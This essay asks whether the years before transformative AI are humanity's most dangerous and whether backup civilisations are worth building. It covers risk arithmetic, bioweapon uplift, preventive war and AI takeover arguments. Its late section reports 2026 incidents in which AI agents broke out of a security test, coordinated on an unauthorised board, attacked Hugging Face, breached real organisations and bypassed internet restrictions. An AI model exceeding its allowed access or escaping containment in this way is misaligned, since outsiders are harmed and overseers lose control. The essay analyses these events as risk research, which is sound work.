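# Are the years before a technological singularity the most dangerous for humanity, and should backup civilisations be built before it?

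## What does it mean to call the years before a singularity the most dangerous?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass humans in every intellectual respect and change becomes too fast and strange to predict. Some writers think humanity's risk of destroying itself rises as that point approaches, because destructive technology arrives before the means to contain it. If they are right, there is a case for a backup civilisation, meaning people, knowledge or both, kept separate so that civilisation could restart after a global catastrophe.

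The case for building backup civilisations first has a timing problem. Suppose a colony on another planet needs thirty years before it can live without supplies from Earth, and AI transforms the world in ten. A disaster that ended the supply flights during those ten years, or the twenty after them, would probably destroy the colony too.

Both figures are close to what people in the space and AI industries say. In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX had turned to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, whereas one on Mars would take more than twenty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). The Independent reported that work on the Mars city is to start in five to seven years, so if the twenty years run from then, the total is close to thirty. Musk's dates change, though, and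 a year earlier he was still aiming to send an uncrewed ship to Mars by the end of 2026. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* says that AI systems matching or exceeding humans in virtually every cognitive domain may emerge within the coming decade, and that some heads of AI companies suggest less than five years.

Backups come in several kinds, and a city on Mars is an extreme one. An archive stores knowledge, and sometimes seeds or tools, but doesn't shelter people. A bunker keeps a small group alive with walls and stored supplies. An island refuge relies on its remoteness and on food that its people can grow or catch. A space settlement puts a population out of reach of any threat that stays on Earth.

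### The singularity and transformative AI

The argument behind the singularity comes from Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

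Good's paper opens with the sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reads this as a Cold War judgement. Good saw the arms race, pollution and war as problems that only better thinking could solve, and he expected machines to provide it. On that view, the dangerous years are those before the machine exists. Good later came to see the machine itself as the danger. In a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines.

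The name is older than its present meaning. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but he seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied the word to greater-than-human intelligence. He saw several ways to get there, among them computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. (By 2007 he was also giving a talk on what might follow if it never happened.)

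Vinge's definition, unlike Good's, makes the singularity the point where "our models must be discarded". He offered only analogies for the days or months after it, such as the rise of humankind among the animals. This makes the risks before and after the singularity hard to compare. If prediction fails there by definition, an estimate of the danger beyond it deserves much less trust than an estimate for next year.

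Since then the word has come to cover so many ideas that it is hard to use in forecasts. *Making AI Inevitable*, a 2025 paper, cites Anders Sandberg's count of nine overlapping theories of what the singularity is. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* sorts common usage into four groups, ranging from the disruption of single industries, as when digital cameras displaced film, to humans no longer being the most intelligent species.

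Forecasters have therefore largely turned to the term "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he also gave a more detailed definition. AI would qualify if it could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. AI used for surveillance or autonomous weapons would also qualify if it became the main driver of an equally large change.

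This definition is based on effects, whereas terms like superintelligence describe what a machine can do. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions then in use and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, because nobody has said exactly what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. But economists can at least look for such a change in wages and output, while no one has a similar way to detect a point where models fail.

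Transformative AI could arrive well before the singularity. Karnofsky meant his term to be the less restrictive one, and he allowed for AI that transforms the world through a few fields while lacking many human abilities. A machine that surpassed people at everything would very likely be transformative too, so transformative AI should come no later than the singularity. A forecast of transformative AI, when used as a proxy for the singularity, therefore probably gives too early a date.

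### Extinction, and two kinds of collapse

The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ greatly for anyone planning a backup. In extinction, nobody is left. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never rebuild. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), described such a world in an interview with Fitch, with an environment so ruined that humans remain foragers permanently. In a recoverable collapse, billions may die and centuries may pass, but civilisation returns.

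Extinction and unrecoverable collapse are existential catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the standard definition in 2002, when he reserved the term "existential risk" for threats that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called disasters that humanity could live through endurable, and excluded them. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical reading of his 2002 essay, objects that the bar is needlessly high and that it demotes planetary violence and mass suffering to a lesser class. The objection has ethical force, but the distinction matters in practice for backups, because much of the value of an archive or refuge lies in borderline cases, where it may help humanity recover from a collapse that would otherwise have been permanent.

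Ord's list also includes a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime takes global power and humanity never gets free of it. In such a world, the population may be large and its knowledge intact. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, could lead to a similar outcome or to extinction. Vinge named physical extinction as one possible result of the singularity, but thought it might not be the most frightening one.

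### Yearly risk and total risk

To compare dangerous periods one needs a unit. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance of catastrophe per year, given survival until then. Suppose it stays constant for *T* years. Cut the period into *n* short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − *hT*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches exp(−*hT*). The cumulative risk, meaning the chance that the catastrophe happens at some time in the period, is the remainder:

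cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

For small values, this is close to *hT*. If the hazard varies, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces *hT*.

A hazard of 1% a year for 5 years gives a total risk of 4.9% under the formula, and a hazard of 0.1% a year for 100 years gives 9.5%. The annual risk is ten times higher in the five-year period, but the disaster is about twice as likely to happen during the century, so either period could fairly be called the "most dangerous".

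The same ambiguity affects claims about AI, where it helps to divide the future into three periods. The run-up lasts from now until transformative AI arrives. The arrival is the months or years in which AI passes human ability and takes on decisive power. The aftermath is everything later. The invented figures below only illustrate how different senses of "most dangerous" can refer to different periods.

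| Period | Length | Hazard per year | Risk over the period, if humanity reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-up | 10 years | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Arrival | 2 years | 3% | 5.8% |
| Aftermath, first part | 200 years | 0.05% | 9.5% |

The arrival has the highest yearly risk of any period in this table. The aftermath has the highest total risk, even though each of its years is safer than any year of the run-up.

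The run-up can also be called the most dangerous period because of its leverage, meaning that action may change more then than at any other time. If work done in those ten years halved the yearly hazard of the arrival, the risk of the arrival would fall from 5.8% to 3.0%, nearly as large a reduction as removing every danger of the run-up itself. Transpolitica takes a strong form of this view, holding that people must act without delay before superintelligent AI emerges and that afterwards it will probably be too late, with humans no longer in control. Philosophers discuss the same idea as the "hinge of history". A period can have high leverage without being especially deadly, and leverage may matter more than the death rate to someone deciding when to start a backup.

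Many authors who warn of danger "before the singularity" are worried about its arrival. Vinge's essay, for example, is about the approach of the singularity, but the extinction he feared would be caused by the new intelligences, in what he called the Post-Human era. Good, in 1998, likewise feared that machines would take over. The dangers of the run-up include a nuclear war before such machines exist and a pandemic that someone engineers with the help of much weaker AI. A refuge that could outlast such a war might give no protection against the machines.

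Writers disagree about how long the arrival of a singularity would take. Vinge mentioned a fictional version in which the major changes take hours, while Transpolitica allows up to a decade. If the arrival takes ten years, one author may count some of those years as part of the singularity while another counts them as the run-up to it. The two may then disagree about "the years before" even if they expect the same events.

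### Background risk and transition risk

The distinction between state and step risks separates dangers that grow with waiting from those that do not. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord also uses it in *The Precipice*. A state risk, or background risk, lasts as long as the condition that creates it. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can happen. The risk from nuclear arsenals also accumulates the longer they exist. A step risk, or transition risk, of which AI is the standard example, comes from going through a change, and a longer wait beforehand does not in itself add to it.

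If *p* is the transition risk of the arrival and *h* is the yearly background hazard during a run-up of *T* years, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *p*) × exp(−*hT*). Postponing the arrival increases *T*, which adds background risk, but it may also reduce *p* if people use the time to make AI safer. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, ten extra years add a risk of about 1%. If the transition risk were 10%, the delay would improve the overall chance of survival only if it reduced the transition risk to below about 9.1%. With a background hazard of 1% a year, the same delay would have to reduce it to below about 0.5%. So even people who agree that AI is the greatest single danger can disagree about whether to hurry if they differ on the size of the background hazard.

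Man-made risks can also be state risks, so the EA Forum entry concludes too quickly that most existential risk probably comes from transitions. Its argument is that state risks tend to be natural, step risks tend to be man-made, and man-made risks are much the larger share. But nuclear weapons are man-made, and the danger from them has kept accumulating since the 1940s. Engineered pandemics pose both kinds of risk. The spread of the technology is a transition, but once many people have it, the danger is there every year.

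A half-built backup protects against neither kind of risk. Background risk accumulates throughout the lead time, which is the years from the decision to build until the backup could work without outside help. A transition might happen only once, and early enough to be over before the backup opens.

### The time of perils

Many of these claims rest on the idea that human history has one especially dangerous period. The astronomer Carl Sagan named it the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he wrote that civilisations that acquire the means to destroy themselves either pass through this period or perish in it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, partly because its descendants could then spread beyond Earth. Ord's "precipice" is the same idea. He told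 Fitch that the era began with the atomic bomb, when the risks humanity poses to itself rose above the natural ones, and that he believes it is the most dangerous era humanity will ever face.

In current usage, according to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, the hypothesis is that existential risk is unusually high now. The researcher Carl Shulman adds that the rate will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. This later fall matters as much as the current peak, because under a constant annual risk, however small, the cumulative risk approaches 100% over time. Lasting survival has a real chance only if the annual risk keeps falling fast enough. For example, a risk that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century adds up to about 13% over all time. It is uncertain whether anything would make the risk fall like that, and the philosopher David Thorstad is the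 best-known sceptic.

The time of perils is also much longer than the run-up to transformative AI. Ord's version began in 1945, and he speaks of surviving "the next few centuries". Someone could accept this view and still deny that the coming ten years are especially dangerous. A colony that took thirty years to build would be ready for most of a peril lasting three centuries, but it would be finished too late if the peril ended with the arrival of AI in ten years.

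## Why would danger rise as a singularity approaches?

Someone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis still needs a reason to think that the next ten years will be more dangerous than the past eighty. Writers on the subject offer several, none of which requires a machine that surpasses people at everything. AI may put destructive technology into the hands of small groups before anyone has built protection against it, and biological weapons worry people most. A state may attack a rival because it expects AI to make that rival unbeatable. Developers in a hurry may also run systems that they can't yet control.

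### Destructive power in more hands

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks only luck has kept people from drawing one, and they could not un-invent it if they did.

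Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult and expensive to produce that only nine states have the weapon. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, didn't know then that a bomb would be so hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. A government could close its physics departments and confiscate glass, but scientists elsewhere would discover the same method. Sooner or later in that world, extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

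Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from preparing illegal acts, and no mechanism reliably solves global problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if every such disaster left billions of survivors.

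Much of the danger comes from numbers. Suppose that *N* people have the means to cause a catastrophe, that a fraction *q* of them tries in a given year, and that each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding. The hazard rate is then

*h* = *N* × *q* × *s*

In an invented example, 30,000 people have the means, one in a million of them tries each year and one attempt in ten succeeds, so the hazard is 0.3% a year. If 3 million people have the means and are no more malicious, the hazard is a hundred times higher, and the chance of at least one success in a year is about 26%.

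The damage from a single attack also matters. Bostrom compares two weapons, either of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one small nuclear device, the great majority of cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the worst of these technologies "recipes for ruin", meaning recipes that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. In *Which Future?* (2026), he adds that vulnerability is a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but couldn't threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, although it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues,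 bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost.

This trend is the best evidence that destructive power is spreading, though its last step is Nielsen's judgement and nobody has yet demonstrated it. The evidence that some people would use such power is firmer. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific training. Its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it, running chemical and biological weapons programmes and killing dozens of people. But Nielsen notes in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that all of the cult's attacks had limited success. The world has been protected by such people's lack of skill, which AI could supply.

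No safe experiment can settle whether a recipe for ruin exists. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question but adds that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. Nielsen argues that the lack of an accidental catastrophe so far doesn't show that catastrophe is hard to cause, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas someone who understands the subject knows where to look. He worries about AI because, although the danger, if it exists, doesn't depend on AI, AI that speeds up science could find in a few years what might otherwise have taken centuries.

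The best objection is that defences improve too. Nielsen himself points out that humanity has usually allowed innovation and dealt with the problems as they appeared, as it did with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It could do the same here by screening orders for genetic material and controlling laboratory equipment, with AI to help. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, extends this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which answers a well-known scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone. The scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin asks what would happen if the defenders had such powers as well as the attacker.

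Fire safety shows how far defence can go without making matches harmless. Nielsen notes that by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on safer materials, building codes, detection and other protections. He thinks something similar could protect buildings against disease if biological disasters became common or severe enough. But he doubts that society could respond quickly enough, because new threats can appear as fast as technology advances, while a response across a whole society can move only as fast as its institutions.

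The balance between attack and defence also differs between fields. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept in *Superintelligence Strategy* that frequently updated software, such as a web browser, can hold up well against attackers. Power grids and water systems are much weaker, because their operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years or even decades. Treatments for a new pathogen take longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario that Buterin criticised, agrees that a friendly AI company of similar strength could build and deploy countermeasures quickly enough, but doubts that such a company would exist by then.

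In the years before a singularity, while human attackers are the main concern, defenders should often have better AI than the attackers. How long protection lags behind a weapon therefore matters more than who wins in the end. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when someone discovers a dangerous technology and closes when affordable protection arrives. With the invented figures above, the chance of disaster would be 7% for a three-month gap and 45% for a two-year gap. To return the yearly hazard to its earlier level, defences would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Good defences could shorten the dangerous period, but they don't rule it out.

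### AI and biological weapons

The best direct evidence on AI and laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

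The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

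They then pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that people were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with AI as without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them a good deal, but it probably didn't triple their chances.

The trial also had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main sequence. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners using mid-2025 models, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

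More worryingly, the AI developer Anthropic concluded in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that, without its safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Both findings can be right because they concern different people. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner often can't. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results fell short of AI models' scores on biology tests. The models gave their participants wrong technical advice quite often, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The two findings also concern different models. The newest in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while it was under way, and Mythos 5 is about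 a year newer. Finally, Anthropic was judging what its model could contribute, whereas the trial measured what people achieved.

The trial tested whether AI increases the number of people with the means, *N* in the formula above. Anthropic's concern is closer to *s*, the chance that a capable group succeeds. If AI mostly helps people who already have skills and money, the hazard rises, but not by the hundredfold that comes from giving everyone the means. I expect the two effects to become harder to separate as models need less expert supervision.

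The main reason to doubt a large effect is that advice is only one part of the work. Most people in the trial failed even with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory while avoiding the police. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models, better tools and more practised users could change it. Safeguards at the large companies also can't cover every model. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, which found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful for dangerous purposes. The evidence so far supports a modest increase in biological risk from AI, but the future size of that increase is very uncertain. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would narrow that uncertainty considerably.

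### A reason to strike first

AI could give states a new motive for war. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the fact that no higher authority protects states. Suppose one state seems close to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state could use the AI to speed up every later military invention. It might find the submarines that carry its rival's nuclear missiles, or learn to shoot the missiles down, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. The rival would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI. The rival may therefore decide to act while it still can.

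A promise of good behaviour wouldn't help much, because nobody could force a state with overwhelming power to keep a promise it made when it was weaker. Bostrom classes situations like this as "safe first strike" vulnerabilities, in which leaders with ordinary motives face incentives to cause mass destruction.

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *r* be the chance that the rival will achieve lasting dominance if left alone, *e* the chance that an attack would prevent it, *L* the loss from living under that dominance, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile to a coldly calculating leader if

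*r* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that *L* is 100, *C* is 30 and *e* is 40%. A leader who puts *r* at 50% expects an attack to avoid a loss of 20, which is less than *C*, and holds back. A leader who puts *r* at 90% expects it to avoid a loss of 36, which is more than *C*, and attacks. Only the leader's belief about AI differs between the two cases. A leader may also feel pressure to attack early, because a later attack is less likely to work if the rival has moved its data centres underground or scattered them.

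There is some historical support for this. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The examples show that intelligent people find the reasoning for preventive attack persuasive, but that governments can reject it when the stakes are very high.

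Hendrycks and colleagues think the same logic could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position. To make it safer, they want states to agree on steps of escalation, be more open about their data centres, and build them far from cities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default, and allows that the threat alone might persuade countries to restrain themselves.

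The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weakness. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, but under MAIM a state has to act on an estimate of how far a rival's research has progressed, and research is easier to hide and misread than a missile. The state might mistake an ambitious but ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, or fail to recognise a real bid. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans, or from the race itself.

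RAND has also studied preventive war over AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the conditions that make such wars more or less likely and applies it to AGI. RAND later issued the analysis as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In this analysis, much depends on what leaders believe about the technology, which is also the best reason to doubt that war is likely. A leader has to believe that AGI is near, that it will bring a decisive and lasting advantage, and that an attack would do more than delay it. A leader who expects rivals to catch up within months has little reason to risk a nuclear war.

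Others at RAND look for ways to weaken the motive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose "AGI Rideout", in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and prepares to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. If a country can cope with coming second, it has less to gain from a desperate attack, and its rivals have less to gain from rushing to be first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games. When he includes dangers that grow during the race and threaten both players, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation can become possible, though this only helps if both governments believe in the shared danger.

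Talks between the United States and China have begun to address the risk of misunderstanding. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune (September 2026) in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

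A channel of this kind could help a government explain that it didn't order an attack when its AI agents break into the other country's networks. It does much less about the fear of permanent inferiority. Neither side can yet count on the other to stop short of dominance, and a few days after the announcement Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). The contacts have probably lowered the chance of accidental war a little, but left the motive for deliberate preventive war much as it was.

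### Imperfectly controlled AI and hurried decisions

An arms race can also do harm without a war, by reducing the time people spend on safety. Developers give AI systems tools and network access to make them more useful, and competition pushes developers to do this before they fully understand how the systems behave. When something goes wrong, they have to respond quickly, and a rival may gain from every week they spend on the problem.

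Bostrom illustrates this kind of pressure with a thought experiment. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it wouldn't. Suppose instead that the calculations had left a 1% chance, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany might get the bomb first. Bostrom finds it unclear what they would have done.

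According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. But they fear that officials racing to build superintelligence might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of it if the alternative was to fall behind. Careful calculations can also be wrong. In 1954, the designers of the American bomb test Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had misjudged how one of the materials would behave.

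An incident in July 2026 gave the worry about control a more practical basis. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it only worked out that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

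The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had also broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up wrongly (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

These incidents are strong evidence that leading developers can temporarily lose control of AI agents, and that the agents can then harm outsiders. They also showed large numbers of agents working together without permission. The incidents are much weaker evidence about existential risk. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Breaking into a company's computers is also far easier than keeping power over people who are trying to switch the system off, and OpenAI contained its agents once it had identified them.

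Optimists reply that safety normally improves this way, as small failures reveal weaknesses before large ones happen, and the companies did slow down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that in September the company announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, after an agent had got past restrictions on its internet access (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). According to Reuters, it also shelved a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

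So companies can pause despite competition, but OpenAI chose when to stop and will also decide when its safeguards are good enough to start again. A company with less money or a smaller lead may decide differently. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Learning from small failures also stops working if AI systems improve so fast that the first serious warning is already a disaster.

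### Direct and indirect routes to extinction

Of these dangers, an engineered pathogen is the one that could most clearly kill everyone even if no machine surpasses human intelligence. It can copy itself, so a small release could in principle spread worldwide. But "existential" is often used loosely in this debate. Nielsen says he uses it as shorthand for a range of disasters, including some that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but not everyone.

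Some biological dangers would affect other species as well as people. Researchers have warned that "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, might escape immune defences and drive many species extinct. Several scientists who had been working towards creating them publicly stopped. Their decision gives some support to the view that institutions can respond in time, but it involved only a small number of researchers who wanted to avoid a catastrophe.

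Preventive war would probably do its damage by causing collapse. A limited strike on data centres might kill few people, but two nuclear powers could escalate the conflict. Nielsen notes that experts disagree about whether a full nuclear exchange could end humanity through the combined effects of direct deaths, nuclear winter and infrastructure breakdown. AI-assisted attacks on power and water systems would probably also do their damage by causing collapse. They could kill a great many people and leave a country unable to deal with a pandemic or a famine, but it is hard to see how they would kill everyone by themselves.

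Hurry is the most indirect of all, because it does harm mainly by making another catastrophe more likely. If competition led developers to skip work that would have kept the transition risk of AI at 10%, and the risk rose to 15%, humanity would be worse off even if nobody died during the run-up. The deaths would come later, from misaligned superintelligence (superhuman AI with aims that conflict with human survival), so a count of disasters before the singularity would miss them.

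The four dangers also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice. Fear of a rival may lead a company to neglect security, a thief may then copy its model, and a terrorist group may use the copy to make a pathogen. That would be one catastrophe with several causes, and better security at the company might have prevented it.

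## Does the greater risk lie in the years before or in the arrival itself?

In the best-known estimates, AI is the most likely single cause of human extinction, and most of that danger comes with the arrival of very powerful systems. Nuclear war and pandemics matter more if the question is about catastrophes that leave survivors. Which period is more dangerous also depends on how long the years before the arrival last, so these comparisons alone don't settle it.

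### The case for the arrival

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who have long warned about AI, hold the most extreme view. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of a team genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence.

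Much of the reasoning behind such pessimism is older than their book. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) takes three of its arguments from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A machine can be highly intelligent without having good goals. A meaningless goal, such as counting the digits of pi, is much easier to program than human flourishing. And almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources, if necessary by covering Earth with mines and power plants until nothing can live there. McAleese adds that a harmful machine takes less work to build than a safe one, so the least careful team may finish first.

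If these arguments are right, most of the danger lies in the arrival, because a machine has to be very capable before it can pursue a bad goal against human resistance. But they only show that a good outcome takes work. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that the work will almost certainly fail, which fewer people accept. McAleese cites two surveys in which experts put the chance of a disastrous outcome from human-level AI at 18% and 5%.

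Ord's 2020 estimates are in the same range and also cover other dangers. For the following century, he put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 10%, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. He put all natural causes together at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at about 1 in 6. McAleese points out that the 10% already allows for a serious effort to make AI safe.

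The longer the run-up, the more non-AI risk falls within it. McAleese combines Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other man-made risks into a total of about 8% for the century. Adding nuclear war, environmental damage and natural causes, and spreading the risk evenly, gives about 0.09% a year. Ten years would carry a risk of 0.9%, less than a tenth of Ord's figure for AI. For the run-up to be as dangerous as the arrival, it would have to last about 115 years, or a ten-year run-up would need a yearly risk more than ten times higher than these figures imply.

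This is the simplest numerical argument that the arrival is the greater risk, but it depends on one person's rough estimates. It also spreads the risk evenly over time, which hides any rise in biological or military danger as AI improves.

### When background risk catches up

Binder (2021) built a minimal model of the trade-off between the two periods, which Bostrom lists among earlier work on the timing of superintelligence. Let *m* be the yearly background hazard, and let *r*(*t*) be the transition risk if people launch the system *t* years from now. Safety work lowers *r*(*t*) as time passes. If a successful launch ends all further risk, which is a large assumption, the chance of surviving both periods has the same form as in the earlier comparison of background and transition risk:

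survival = exp(−*mt*) × (1 − *r*(*t*))

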